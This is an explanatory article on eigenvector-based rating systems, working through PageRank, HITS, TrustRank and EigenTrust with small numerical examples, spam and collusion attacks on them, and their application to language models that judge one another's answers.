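# Eigenvector-based rating systems, from PageRank to language models that judge each other

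## Background: endorsements weighted by the standing of the endorser

An eigenvector-based rating system scores the members of a network by the endorsements they receive from one another, giving more weight to endorsements from high-scoring members. An endorsement is any recorded sign that one member favours another, such as a link between web pages, a good download from a fellow file sharer or a citation in a journal. The best-known system is PageRank, which Google's founders devised in the late 1990s to rank web pages. EigenTrust rates members of file-sharing networks in a similar way, and Eigenfactor rates scholarly journals. Eigenmorality, an idea from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, scores players in a game by whom they cooperate with. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) applies the same calculation to language models that judge one another's answers.

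The simplest way to rate by endorsement is to count endorsements. This works tolerably when the endorsers are similar but poorly when they differ, because an obscure endorser adds as much as a respected one. Lawrence Page, one of Google's founders, made this complaint in the PageRank patent, *Method for Node Ranking in a Linked Database* (2001), where he observed that a document cited once on an obscure page gets the same count as one cited once on a famous page.

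The impact factor, the usual measure of a journal, is roughly the average number of citations per recent article. In *Citation Influence for Journal Aggregates of Scientific Publications* (1976), Pinski and Narin objected that it gives every citation equal weight, regardless of the citing journal, and that it ignores differences in citation habits between fields. Biochemists list many references and astronomers far fewer, so a citation may be worth quite different amounts in the two fields.

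The obvious repair is to define a member as important if important members endorse it. This definition is circular, as the people who first tried it knew. *PageRank* (Franceschet, 2010) describes a 1949 paper by John Seeley on which children in a group choose which others. For Seeley, a child's popularity depends on the popularity of the children who chose that child, theirs depends on the children who chose them, and so on in an "indefinitely repeated reflection". But a rule that defines every score in terms of the other scores is a set of simultaneous equations, with one equation for each unknown, and such a set can have a definite solution despite the circularity.

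### The circle as an equation

Take a network of n members and give each of them one unit of endorsement to hand out. The trust matrix T is a table recording how they divide it: the entry T_ij, in row i and column j, is the share of member i's unit that goes to member j. Every row therefore sums to 1. A page with eighty links gives each link one eightieth, which also takes care of the biochemists and their long reference lists. Now write t for the row of scores, with t_j the score of member j. The rule that important members confer importance becomes

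t_j = t_1 T_1j + t_2 T_2j + … + t_n T_nj

for every member j, or t = tT in matrix shorthand. Scores that satisfy this are eigenvector scores. By convention they sum to 1.

Page's patent has a small example that a reader can solve on paper. There are three web pages. A links to B and to C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. Writing a, b and c for the scores, the equations are

a = c
b = a/2
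c = a/2 + b

and together with a + b + c = 1 they give a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.4.

In practice, power iteration is used to solve these millions of equations. It starts from equal scores and repeatedly applies the trust matrix until the scores stop changing. On each pass, every page splits its current score among the pages it links to, and its new score is the sum of the shares it receives.

| Pass | A | B | C |
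|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| 4 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 5/12 |
| 8 | 0.396 | 0.208 | 0.396 |
| Limit | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The scores overshoot and swing back, but every four passes cut the remaining error to a quarter of its size.

A and C have equal scores, even though C has two incoming links and A has one, because each receives the other's entire score. A's only incoming link is from C, which links nowhere else, so A receives all of C's score. C's incoming links are from A and B. A sends half of its score directly to C and the other half to B, which passes it all on to C.

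A and B each have one incoming link, so a plain count of links would rank them equally. The equation gives A twice B's score because B's link carries only half of a score of 0.4. As Franceschet notes, a page's score depends on how many pages link to it, how many links those pages contain, and those pages' own scores.

### When there is one answer, and when iteration finds it

A row of numbers is an eigenvector of a matrix if multiplying it by the matrix changes its overall size but not its proportions. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is the eigenvalue. In t = tT the multiplication leaves the row unchanged, so t is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, called a left eigenvector because t stands to the left of T. A column of equal numbers to the right of T is also unchanged, because every row of T sums to 1. That column cannot rank anyone, but it proves that 1 is an eigenvalue of T. Since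 a matrix has the same eigenvalues from either side, some row t must solve t = tT too. Vigna (2009), in *Spectral Ranking*, gives this argument for Seeley's children and adds that Seeley never asked whether the solution was unique.

When each member's score depends on the scores of its endorsers, there may be more than one valid set of scores. Suppose a network consists of two cliques whose members endorse only members of their own clique. The equations determine the relative scores within each clique, but not how to divide the total between the two. The Perron-Frobenius theorem, which Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius proved between 1907 and 1912, guarantees exactly one set of scores summing to 1, with every score above zero, if every member can be reached from every other by following endorsements.

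A network can fail this condition less obviously and still produce scores. In *Eigenvector-like measures of centrality for asymmetric relations*, Bonacich and Lloyd (2001) scored the elite families of early fifteenth-century Florence by marriage, counting it as an endorsement when one family sent a son to marry into another. Twelve families scored zero. Six of them had received no sons-in-law, so a zero was reasonable on this measure, but the other six had received some. The Bischeri, for instance, took a son-in-law from the Guadagni, who had taken one from the Fioravanti. Nobody had married into the Fioravanti, so they had no standing to pass on, and all three families scored zero. Bonacich and Lloyd fixed this by giving every family a little status from outside the network.

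Power iteration may fail to reach a solution even when it is unique. Suppose B links to A instead of C in Page's example, so that A links to B and C, and both link back to A. The equations have a single solution, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Starting from equal scores, the first pass gives (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), the next returns to equal scores, and the two alternate forever. This happens because every route from A back to A takes an even number of steps, so the scores move back and forth between A and the other two members. In the original example, a route from A back to A can take two steps or three, and this mix of lengths makes the swings die out. In general, the lengths of the routes from a member back to itself must share no common factor above 1.

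Real networks often violate one or both of these conditions. PageRank enforces them by teleportation, which allocates a fixed share of every member's endorsement according to a chosen distribution, regardless of that member's preferences.

### The score as time spent

We can also interpret t through a random walk, which many people find easier. A walker starts at any member and keeps moving forever, choosing each next step at random with the probabilities in the current member's row of T. When both conditions hold, t_j is the long-run share of time that the walker spends at member j. Page's patent describes the walker as a web surfer who keeps clicking on links. For journals, *The Eigenfactor Metrics* (West, Bergstrom and Bergstrom, 2010) describes a researcher in a library who follows one random citation after another forever.

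The three-page example confirms this reading. Every trip that starts at A goes to C, directly or through B, and then returns to A. Half the trips take two steps and half take three, for an average of two and a half. Each trip includes one visit to A, one visit to C and, on average, half a visit to B. Dividing these counts by two and a half gives 0.4 for A, 0.4 for C and 0.2 for B.

The random walk depends only on the links between pages, not on what the pages contain. As Page acknowledged, links direct attention, and a high rank means that many people, or important people, consider the document valuable. The score therefore measures a consensus property, such as prestige, which a member has because of how the community regards it. Accuracy does not depend on the community's regard, so a high score is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the endorsers can recognise it.

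### A much-rediscovered idea

The calculation began with chess, over a century before it became famous. Vigna reports that in 1873 the Austrian player Oscar Gelbfuhs proposed re-scoring a tournament by giving each player the points of everyone they had beaten, plus half the points of everyone they had drawn with. In 1895 Edmund Landau, then eighteen and later a well-known mathematician, noticed that when this step is repeated, the ranking can depend on when one stops.

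Weighting each result by the opponent's score can change a ranking considerably. *Landau on Chess Tournaments and Google's PageRank* (Sinn and Ziegler, 2022) works through a six-player example that Maurice Kendall published in 1955. Player 4 is last on ordinary points, with one and a half, but one of those points came from beating player 1, who shares the lead. One round of re-scoring moves player 4 into a four-way tie for third, and a second round puts player 4 alone in third. Landau avoided repeated rounds by looking directly for scores that stay in the same proportions after re-scoring. Such a set of scores is an eigenvector.

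Landau did not recommend the method for actual tournaments, because a player can get a better result and receive a lower score. If player 1 beats both opponents, and players 2 and 3 draw with each other, the eigenvector scores are in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1. If the prize money is divided in proportion to the scores, players 2 and 3 get a sixth each. But if player 2 beats player 3 instead, player 2 gets nothing, because player 3 has beaten nobody and so has a score of zero, and a win over a player with a score of zero adds nothing. The effect is extreme here because these small tournaments break the reachability condition, but the incentive problem is real. When standing depends on the standing of others, doing well against a rival can lower the rival's standing enough to make the result worthless.

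Few of the later inventors knew of Landau. West and colleagues credit the sociologist Phillip Bonacich with introducing the idea in 1972, as a way to find the important people in a communication network. Vigna traces it to Landau, 77 years earlier, and notes that Bonacich's paper, *Factoring and Weighting Approaches to Status Scores and Clique Identification* (1972), cites neither Landau nor Seeley. The paper did add a proof that three quite different techniques for scoring popularity lead to essentially the same solution where ties are mutual.

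Four years later Pinski and Narin applied the calculation to journals. They defined a journal's influence weight as the sum of the citations it receives, each multiplied by the weight of the citing journal, divided by the number of references the journal makes. In t = tT the division is by the citing journal's references instead, but multiplying each journal's weight by its own number of references gives totals that satisfy t = tT exactly. *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* (2024) identifies this total influence as PageRank without teleportation. Influence weight and total influence can rank journals in opposite orders. In data from 1973, *Physical Review Letters* had an influence weight of 3.42, against 1.42 for *Physical Review* and an average of 1, but *Physical Review* printed about four times as many papers, which were also longer, and had nearly three times the total influence.

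All these systems use a single score both to rate a member and to weight its endorsements of others. Jon Kleinberg's HITS, which appeared in 1998 at about the same time as PageRank, uses two. A page gets a high authority score if good hubs link to it, and a high hub score if it links to good authorities. In one of Franceschet's examples, the three best hubs in the network are pages that receive no links, because everything they link to is good. PageRank gives these pages the minimum score and so gives their links little weight. The separate hub score makes HITS easier to manipulate, since anyone can raise a hub score by adding outgoing links. Whether those who are good at something are also good judges of it is a factual question, and the answer may well differ between web pages and language models.

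### Language models as judges

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. Comparing such models requires grading their replies. A few lines of code can grade multiple-choice answers against a key, but free text is harder to grade. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), which draws its questions from Japan's national school tests, uses software to grade the multiple-choice items and relies on human raters and GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, for the open-ended ones.

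In that last role GPT-4o is a language-model judge, which is a language model that reads a question, an answer and some criteria, and returns a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. The judge may give one answer a mark, say from 1 to 10, pick the better of two answers, or grade an answer against a reference answer, which helps when the judge's knowledge is unreliable. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the practice arose because automatic metrics were too rigid for open-ended writing and human grading was too laborious. Developers now use the verdicts to compare models and to train them, either as a reward signal or as a filter on machine-written training data.

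One can sometimes test how far to trust a judge. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that do not exist and uses a judge to decide whether each reply declines to answer. Four people labeled 120 of the replies, and the judge agreed with the other annotators at least as often as any one person did. This is reassuring for a yes-or-no question on which people can mostly be expected to agree.

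Readers can reasonably disagree about whether a reply is kind, since one may see genuine care where another sees a performance of it. Chang and colleagues built their method for subjective traits like this, which may have no correct labels, so the method uses none. Human opinion could be used instead, but people also disagree, and their judgments are slow and expensive to collect. Chang and colleagues therefore have a group of models do the judging, each by its own interpretation of the written criteria, and then combine the verdicts.

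When language models judge each other's answers, combining their judgments raises the old question of whose endorsement should count for more. Each model in the group both judges answers and has its own answers judged. A statistical step turns each judge's preferences into a row of shares. The rows form a trust matrix T, and solving t = tT gives the weights. The counterpart of PageRank's random walker is the post of judge, which passes from model to model. If each judge handed the post to whichever model it thought gave the best answer, t_j would be the share of time that model j served as judge.

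## PageRank: scoring web pages by their links

PageRank also started from a subjective quality. In *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Rajeev Motwani and Terry Winograd of Stanford granted that a page's importance depends on the reader's interests, knowledge and attitudes. They argued that one can still say much objectively about the relative importance of pages, because links reflect how much interest and attention people have given to each.

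The argument assumes that a link is an endorsement, which is only roughly true. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, argued in *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* (1999) that anyone who links to a page confers some authority on it. But he noted that many links exist only for navigation, such as a link back to a site's main menu, and others are paid advertisements.

### Why counting links failed

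Early search engines matched the words in a query to the words on a page, and often missed the best page. Kleinberg observed that over a million pages used the word "Harvard", and that the university's home page was not the one that used it most. Yahoo!, Excite and AltaVista did not call themselves search engines on their own pages. Links can identify such pages because other people's pages point to them.

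Ranking pages by the number of links to them also favors pages that are popular for reasons unrelated to the query. When Kleinberg gathered pages related to the query "java" and ranked them by incoming links, the top results included two good sites about the programming language, but also advertisements for Caribbean vacations and the home page of Amazon's bookshop. A popular page has many incoming links whatever the topic, so it ranks high in almost any collection that includes it.

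Links are also easy to create. A journal citation has to get past an editor and usually a referee, whereas anyone can put up a thousand web pages in an afternoon and link them all to another page. Even honest links can inflate a count. If a design firm puts a credit link at the bottom of every page of a client's site, one business arrangement counts as hundreds of endorsements.

Weighting the links helps with both problems, but the plain equation t = tT fails on the real web because some groups of pages have links coming in and none going out.

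### Rank sinks and teleportation

In Page's three-page example, A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Now we add two pages, X and Y, that link only to each other, and a link from C to X. All five pages start with a score of 0.2, so A, B and C total 0.6. On every pass, half of C's score goes to X, and none of it returns because the scores of X and Y pass only between those two pages. The total for A, B and C falls to 0.21 after four passes and 0.04 after ten. In the limit, X and Y have 0.5 each and the other three have nothing.

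Page and colleagues called such a loop a rank sink and addressed it with teleportation. They called the chosen distribution that receives the fixed share the "rank source", E. In the random walk, the surfer sometimes gets bored and jumps to a page drawn from E.

In the usual modern version, which Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, set out, E treats all n pages equally and 85% of each page's score follows the links:

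t_j = 0.85 (t_1 T_1j + t_2 T_2j + … + t_n T_nj) + 0.15/n

The 0.85 is the damping factor. With five pages, each gets 0.15/5 = 0.03 from the jumps, and the equations for the example become

a = 0.03 + 0.425c
b = 0.03 + 0.425a
c = 0.03 + 0.425a + 0.85b
x = 0.03 + 0.425c + 0.85y
y = 0.03 + 0.85x

The solution is a = 0.080, b = 0.064, c = 0.119, x = 0.382 and y = 0.355. A, B and C have scores again, so one can rank them.

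Teleportation stops a sink from taking the whole score, but X and Y still have 74% of it. On each pass, the pair receives 0.06 from the jumps and about 0.05 from C's link, and loses 15% of its score. The score stops growing when that loss equals the intake of 0.11, which happens at 0.74. In general, a closed group of pages ends up with 1/0.15, or nearly seven, times the score that flows into it on each pass. Similarly, in a lecture example by Leskovec and Ghashami (2023) with a damping factor of 0.8, a page that links only to itself gets 21/33 of the score in a network of three pages.

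### Speed, and pages with no links

Teleportation also guarantees a single solution that power iteration will reach. When any two sets of scores that each sum to 1 go through the formula, the jumps add the same amounts to both, so they cancel when one set is subtracted from the other. The links can redistribute the remaining difference but cannot enlarge it, and the damping factor cuts it to at most 85% of its previous size. Repeated passes therefore bring any two sets of starting scores together, whatever the pattern of links.

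The same argument shows how fast the calculation converges. *Jordan Canonical Form of the Google Matrix* states in terms of eigenvalues that the error after k passes shrinks like the damping factor raised to the power k. Page and colleagues reported that the scores settled to within a tolerable error in 52 passes on 322 million links, and in about 45 passes on half as many. With a damping factor of 0.85, 52 passes cut the initial error to about a five-thousandth of its size or less, and this bound does not depend on the size of the network. A damping factor of 0.99 would need over 800 passes for the same guarantee.

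There is no deep reason for choosing 0.85. Boldi, Santini and Vigna, in *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor* (2005), called the choice "eminently empirical" and noted that most people kept Brin and Page's original suggestion. A higher value makes the scores depend more on the links, but it slows the calculation and lets sinks accumulate more score. At 0.99 a closed group would accumulate a score a hundred times its intake, compared with twice its intake at 0.5.

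Pages with no outgoing links cause a different problem, because their rows in the trust matrix are empty. Any score that reaches such a page is lost on the next pass, and the total falls below 1. Page and colleagues removed these pages, calculated the scores of the rest and then put them back, reasoning that a page with no outgoing links does not directly affect any other page's score. The usual method now is to treat the page as if it linked to every page on the web. A surfer who reaches it then jumps to a random page, and its row sums to 1 like the others.

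### Choosing where the jumps go

E can favour some pages over others. Page and colleagues tried sending every jump to a single page, first the home page of Netscape, whose browser many newcomers to the web used, and then that of John McCarthy, a well-known computer scientist at Stanford. Each time, the chosen page ranked first, followed by the pages it linked to. Stanford's computer science pages ranked higher when the jumps went to McCarthy's page than when they went to Netscape's. This method, called personalised PageRank, brings back some of the subjectivity that Page and colleagues had acknowledged at the start, because two readers with different starting pages get different rankings from the same links.

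The five-page example shows how much the choice can matter. Every column uses the same links, and every column with jumps uses a damping factor of 0.85.

| Page | No jumps | Jumps spread evenly | All jumps to A | All jumps to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.080 | 0.225 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.064 | 0.096 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.119 | 0.177 | 0 |
| X | 0.5 | 0.382 | 0.271 | 0.541 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.231 | 0.459 |

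When all jumps go to A, A's score nearly triples and it overtakes C. When all jumps go to X, the first three pages score zero, because no chain of links leads from X to any of them.

No way of distributing the random jumps across pages is neutral. Spreading them evenly means deciding that every page deserves the same head start, even a spam page created that morning. Leaving them out gives the whole score to the sinks. The links alone therefore do not determine the ranking, and whoever runs the system has to decide how to handle the jumps using information from outside the network.

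### Kleinberg's two scores

PageRank passes importance directly from one important page to another. Kleinberg thought this suited scientific journals better than the web. Leading journals in a field cite each other extensively, but Honda's site does not link to Toyota's, and search engines do not link to their rivals. Fairly obscure pages, such as an enthusiast's list of carmakers, connect the leading pages on such topics by linking to several of them.

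HITS uses hub scores to find these pages. A page's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. Every score starts at 1, and each round updates the two kinds of score in turn and then rescales them. Twenty rounds were almost always enough for the top results to stop changing.

HITS runs again for each query on a small collection of pages, whereas PageRank scores the whole web once. Kleinberg took the top 200 results from AltaVista, then added the pages they linked to and up to 50 of the pages that linked to each of them. This usually gave between 1,000 and 5,000 pages. He also deleted links between pages on the same domain, because most of them were navigational.

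A small example shows what the second score adds. Suppose two enthusiasts' pages each link to Honda, Toyota and Ford, while three unrelated pages each link only to a holiday advertisement, and nobody links to any of these five pages. A plain count puts the advertisement first, with three links against two for each carmaker. PageRank widens the lead, giving the advertisement more than twice a carmaker's score, because the five linking pages all have the same minimal score but each enthusiast's page splits its score three ways.

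HITS gives the opposite order. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the carmakers' authority scores by six, because two hubs link to each carmaker and each of those hubs links to three carmakers. The advertisement's score only triples, because its three hubs link to no other page. The carmakers overtake the advertisement in the second round, and its share of the total score approaches zero as the rounds continue.

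Let L be a table with a 1 in row i, column j if page i links to page j, and a 0 otherwise. The authority scores form an eigenvector of LᵀL, where Lᵀ is L with its rows and columns swapped. The entry of LᵀL for Honda and Toyota is the number of pages that link to both, so two rivals can raise each other's scores even if neither links to the other. When Kleinberg started from Honda's home page, a count of incoming links put Netscape, Yahoo! and a free-speech campaign in the top ten, while HITS returned ten carmakers.

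PageRank merges the two scores, so it can't show that some pages, like the enthusiasts', are good guides without being good destinations. HITS keeps the scores separate, but computes them only from agreement between hubs, which is easy to fake. Gyöngyi and colleagues found spammers copying the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites, in some cases apparently to raise their own hub scores. Kleinberg had foreseen a related kind of collusion and suggested counting at most four to eight links from any one domain to a given page, though he did not use this limit in his experiments.

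### Link farms and TrustRank

People originally thought PageRank was hard to manipulate because its scores depend on the whole web, so a few local changes to the links have little effect. The textbook chapter *Link Analysis* credits Google as the first search engine to defeat the spammers who had made search almost useless. Spammers then began manipulating links, often with link farms, which are sets of bogus pages created to raise a target page's score.

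The formula shows why link farms work. If a spammer creates 1,000 pages that link only to the target, and the target links back to all of them, the target scores 460 times as much as the average page, even with no links from the rest of the web. This score comes from teleportation. When the jumps go evenly to all pages, every new page receives 0.15/n, however worthless it is, and the farm's links direct these small amounts to the target. The links back to the farm keep the score circulating, as X and Y did.

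TrustRank, developed by Gyöngyi and colleagues at Stanford and Yahoo!, is PageRank with all the random jumps going to a set of websites that a person has checked, instead of to every page. EigenTrust had done something similar with trusted peers a year earlier. A link farm that no trusted site links to, directly or through other pages, gets a score of zero no matter how many pages it has. The method relies on the observation that people who make good pages rarely link to bad ones. Spammers can still get links from good sites by posting them on unmoderated message boards. They can also set up a "honey pot", a set of useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to spam, and wait for honest people to link to it.

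Choosing the trusted sites took a lot of human work. The team started with AltaVista's index from August 2003, grouped into 31 million sites, and ran PageRank with every link reversed to find sites that led to many others. Many of the highest-ranking sites were spam, mostly copies of the Open Directory, so the team kept only those among the top 25,000 that appeared in a major web directory, about 7,900 sites. They examined 1,250 of these by hand and accepted 178. Each was controlled by an identifiable organization, such as a university, government department or company, because such sites are less likely to turn into spam later.

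To test TrustRank, the researchers sorted the sites by PageRank, cut the list into twenty groups that each had 5% of the total score, and drew fifty sites at random from each group. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. In the second group, which covered roughly the 87th to the 751st site in the PageRank order, almost 20% of the usable sites were spam. In the ninth and tenth groups, half were. When the researchers ranked the sites by TrustRank instead, with groups of the same sizes, the top five groups had practically no spam.

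That is a large improvement, although each group's percentage comes from a few dozen sites at most. Gyöngyi also classified the sites himself, after watching professional spam-hunters work, because no expert from a search company had the time. The blatant cases were probably easy to classify, but for the others, the finding is that TrustRank's results match one well-informed person's judgment.

TrustRank gives a good site a score of zero if no chain of links leads to it from a trusted site. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so every one of them outside the trusted set scored zero, good or bad. Wu, Goel and Davison added in *Topical TrustRank* (2006) that a trusted set may cover some topics poorly, and that TrustRank is biased towards larger communities. They divided the trusted sites by topic, calculated separate scores for each topic and then combined them.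 This makes the coverage more even, but somebody still has to choose the topics and the trusted sites for each.

### What PageRank does in Google Search now

Google still uses PageRank, as one component among many. Its public guide to its ranking systems lists PageRank as part of the core systems, with the note that the way it works has "evolved a lot" since the original paper. According to *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes that the U.S. Department of Justice published in the antitrust case over Google's search business, Google uses over 100 raw signals, and PageRank is one of the factors in its measure of page quality. Other signals draw on the words on the page, users' clicks and machine-learning models.

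In its remedies ruling that September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) called PageRank "a key quality signal". The court refused the government's request that Google share its quality measures with competitors, in part because those measures come mostly from sources other than user data. Its example was PageRank, which counts links created by people who make web pages. Competitors can crawl those pages too.

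Link-based scores have needed a lot of support from other measures. According to *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), another exhibit from the case, Google set up a team to work on page quality because of trouble with content farms, which paid students 50 cents an article to write thousands of articles on each topic. In 2012 Google introduced Penguin, a system to combat link spam, and in 2016 it made Penguin part of core ranking.

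The notes of Kim's call describe PageRank as a signal "relating to distance from a known good source". They give no formula, but the description sounds much closer to TrustRank than to the version with evenly spread jumps. If it is accurate, a page's score now depends partly on which sources Google considers good.

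## EigenTrust: scoring file sharers by each other's experience

The TrustRank team could pick websites from a search engine's list and inspect them by hand. Gnutella, a file-sharing network of the early 2000s, had no such list and no company in charge. Each user's computer, or peer, stored files, answered other peers' searches and sent copies directly to whoever asked. Users knew a peer only by a username, which its owner could drop at any time. Some people used this freedom to spread viruses, but far more often, malicious peers answered almost every search with a decoy, a file that had been tampered with or did not work.

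Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed rating peers instead of files, since a malicious peer can produce any number of fake files. eBay already rated its buyers and sellers, but it used its own servers to add up six months of feedback. EigenTrust had to work without a central server and without revealing users' identities. It also had to run with little overhead, resist groups of conspirators, and give cheats no reason to rejoin under a new name.

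### From downloads to endorsements

After each download, the receiving peer marks the file as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Peer i's balance with peer j is the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones:

s_ij = sat(i, j) − unsat(i, j)

EigenTrust replaces negative balances with zero and divides each of the others by the total for the row, which gives the trust matrix:

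T_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / (max(s_i1, 0) + max(s_i2, 0) + … + max(s_in, 0))

Suppose a network has four users called Ann, Bob, Sue and Max. The table shows what Ann and Bob have downloaded, and how each then divides one unit of endorsement.

| | Ann | Bob | Sue | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's downloads from | – | 7 good, 1 bad | 2 good | 3 bad |
| Ann's endorsement of | – | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bob's downloads from | 3 good | – | 1 good | none |
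| Bob's endorsement of | 0.75 | – | 0.25 | 0 |

Dividing by the row total limits each user's voting power. Otherwise, Max could outvote everybody else by reporting a million perfect downloads from a friend. Whatever numbers he reports, he has only one unit of endorsement to give, and it is weighted by his own score.

The division also discards information. Ann has had three bad files from Max and Bob has never dealt with him, yet both rows have a zero in Max's column, so a known cheat looks the same as a stranger. The shares are also only relative, so two suppliers with equal shares from a peer may both be excellent or both be mediocre. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged these losses and accepted them because normalised rows keep the total score constant. Otherwise the network would have to rescale every score on every pass, which takes a lot of work when the scores are spread across thousands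 of computers.

Because the subtraction compares quantities and not rates, it can favor a busy peer over a more reliable one. A peer that has sent someone 100 good files and 20 bad ones has a balance of 80, while a peer that has sent 10 good files and no bad ones has a balance of 10, so the first gets eight times the endorsement of the second.

### Transitive trust

Most peers have dealt with only a few others, so their own records give them little information about the rest of the network. Ann can learn more by asking Bob and Sue for their opinions, weighting Bob's at 0.75 and Sue's at 0.25. She can then ask the people they trust, and so on. If the network meets the two conditions for power iteration, every peer that keeps asking arrives at the same scores, which are the solution of t = tT.

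This procedure relies on transitive trust. Kamvar and colleagues assumed that a peer who supplies genuine files will probably also tell the truth about other peers. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary users, since someone who deletes broken files will probably rate downloads with some care too. It is much weaker for an attacker who knows how the scores work, because the attacker can supply good files to gain influence over everyone else's score.

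### Pre-trusted peers

A malicious collective, whose members endorse only one another, is a rank sink like those on the web. EigenTrust's remedy is teleportation to a pre-trusted set, such as the network's designers and first users, who have little reason to wreck what they built. Each pass computes

t(k+1) = (1 − a) t(k) T + a p

where t(k) is the row of scores after k passes, a is the fixed share, and p divides that share among the pre-trusted peers and gives nothing to anyone else. (The original paper calls the trust matrix C and writes the scores as a column, so its formula has the transposed matrix in front: (1 − a) Cᵀ t(k) + a p.)

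Power iteration also starts from the distribution p, which usually makes the scores converge faster when the network contains malicious peers. The same distribution fills the row of any peer that has no positive balances, so a newcomer with no experience of other peers is treated as trusting the pre-trusted set.

As with link farms under TrustRank, a collective that no outsider endorses now scores zero. It can still multiply any trust it gets from honest peers.

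This protection depends on the pre-trusted peers, which Kamvar and colleagues called essential. They warned that no pre-trusted peer must belong to a malicious collective, and suggested choosing very few. Suppose one of three pre-trusted peers joins a collective that endorses only its own members. On every pass the collective receives a third of the teleported score, and it loses score only through teleportation, so it ends up with at least a third of all the score in the network, regardless of a.

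Kamvar and colleagues considered how to choose the pre-trusted peers an interesting question, but outside the scope of their paper. The question is awkward for a system that was supposed to have no central authority. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, argue that EigenTrust cannot count as fully distributed for this reason. The pre-trusted peers need not stand out, though. In the 2003 simulations, their scores were above average but rarely the highest.

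The rest of the calculation can run on the peers themselves. Each peer's new score depends only on the peers that have downloaded from it, and in a simulated network of 1,000 peers the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds of messages. Because a peer could lie about its own score, EigenTrust has several other peers calculate it. These are picked by a mathematical function of the peer's identifier, and a majority vote resolves any disagreement. Kamvar and colleagues estimated that a collective with over 40% of the network could influence these votes, and their tests of the scores assume that peers calculate them honestly.

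### Choosing whom to download from

The scores are only useful if they affect who supplies the files. Kamvar and colleagues tested the obvious rule, downloading from the highest-scoring peer that answers a search, on a simulated network of twenty good peers, with no malicious or pre-trusted ones. One peer's share of the traffic kept growing, and it was on course to supply nearly every download it could. A different peer led in each run, so its lead owed a lot to luck. An early advantage brought a peer more downloads, which earned it more endorsements and therefore still more downloads.

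They then had each peer choose whom to download from at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores. The busiest peer now handled 8% of the downloads, compared with 5% under an equal division, and the network was just as good at avoiding fake files. A newcomer starts with a score of zero and would never be chosen, so they also reserved a 10% chance for such peers.

### Tests against cheats and collectives

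The main simulations used a small network, by default with 60 good peers, 42 malicious peers and 3 pre-trusted peers. The conditions favoured the attackers. Malicious peers connected to the best-connected peers in the network and answered a large share of the searches, and 5% of the files that good peers sent were bad by mistake. Each experiment ran for 30 cycles, with scores recalculated after every cycle, and the results are averages over five runs. Kamvar and colleagues called each strategy for the malicious peers a threat model.

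In threat model A, malicious peers act alone. They always send fake files, and they endorse anyone who sends fake files to them. The researchers kept 63 good peers, including the 3 pre-trusted ones, and raised the malicious share of the network from zero to 70% in steps of ten points. With EigenTrust on, about 10% of downloads were fake, and good peers' own mistakes would account for roughly half of those.

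In threat model B, the malicious peers know each other in advance and form a ring. Each one gives its whole endorsement to the next, so a random walker following endorsements could never leave. When 40% of peers were malicious, 87% of downloads were fake if peers picked their suppliers at random, and about 10% if they used the scores. The ring barely raised its members' scores, but Kamvar and colleagues noted that it would have raised them heavily without pre-trusted peers.

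In threat model C, the ring's members send some good files as camouflage. This works better because honest peers now endorse them. In an experiment with 20 malicious peers and 53 good ones, the damage peaked when the malicious peers sent good files half the time, and 28% of downloads were bad. Below one half, a malicious peer sends more bad files than good, so its balance with each honest peer eventually turns negative and it loses that peer's endorsement. The camouflage also requires attackers to keep and send real files, which is much of the network's work.

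These results are encouraging but limited. The simulations used only a hundred peers, although Kamvar and colleagues reported that their conclusions held in the larger networks they tried. The pre-trusted peers were always honest, so the experiments never tested the assumption the defence most depends on. And in none of the strategies so far does a peer send good files while rating others dishonestly. A peer in the ring lies about other peers, but it also sends fake files, which expose it.

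### Spies

In threat model D, some malicious peers act as spies. They send only good files, which earns them real endorsements from honest peers, and they pass the resulting standing to the malicious peers that send fakes. This attacks transitive trust, because downloads from a spy never reveal that its ratings of other peers are dishonest.

The four-person example shows how well this can work. Ann is the only pre-trusted peer and a is 0.15. Sue has sent Ann and Bob three good files and no bad ones, so each gives her a quarter of their endorsement. Sue gives all of hers to Max, and Max gives all of his to Sue. The scores are then

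- Ann 0.25
- Bob 0.16
- Sue 0.32
- Max 0.27

Max has never sent anyone a good file, but he outranks both honest users. If Sue had endorsed Ann instead, Max's score would be zero.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 63 good peers and 40 malicious ones, and varied how many of the 40 were spies. For 500 good uploads, the attackers achieved around 5,000 fake downloads, compared with about 2,500 for the same number of good uploads under camouflage. The network still did better with the scores than without them, but the researchers thought attackers would probably choose spying against a system like theirs. Their account of how many spies an attacker needs is confusing. They single out the set-up with no spies as nearly as damaging as the rest, for only about 100 good uploads. The "no spies" label is probably a mistake, because without spies nobody would make those uploads.

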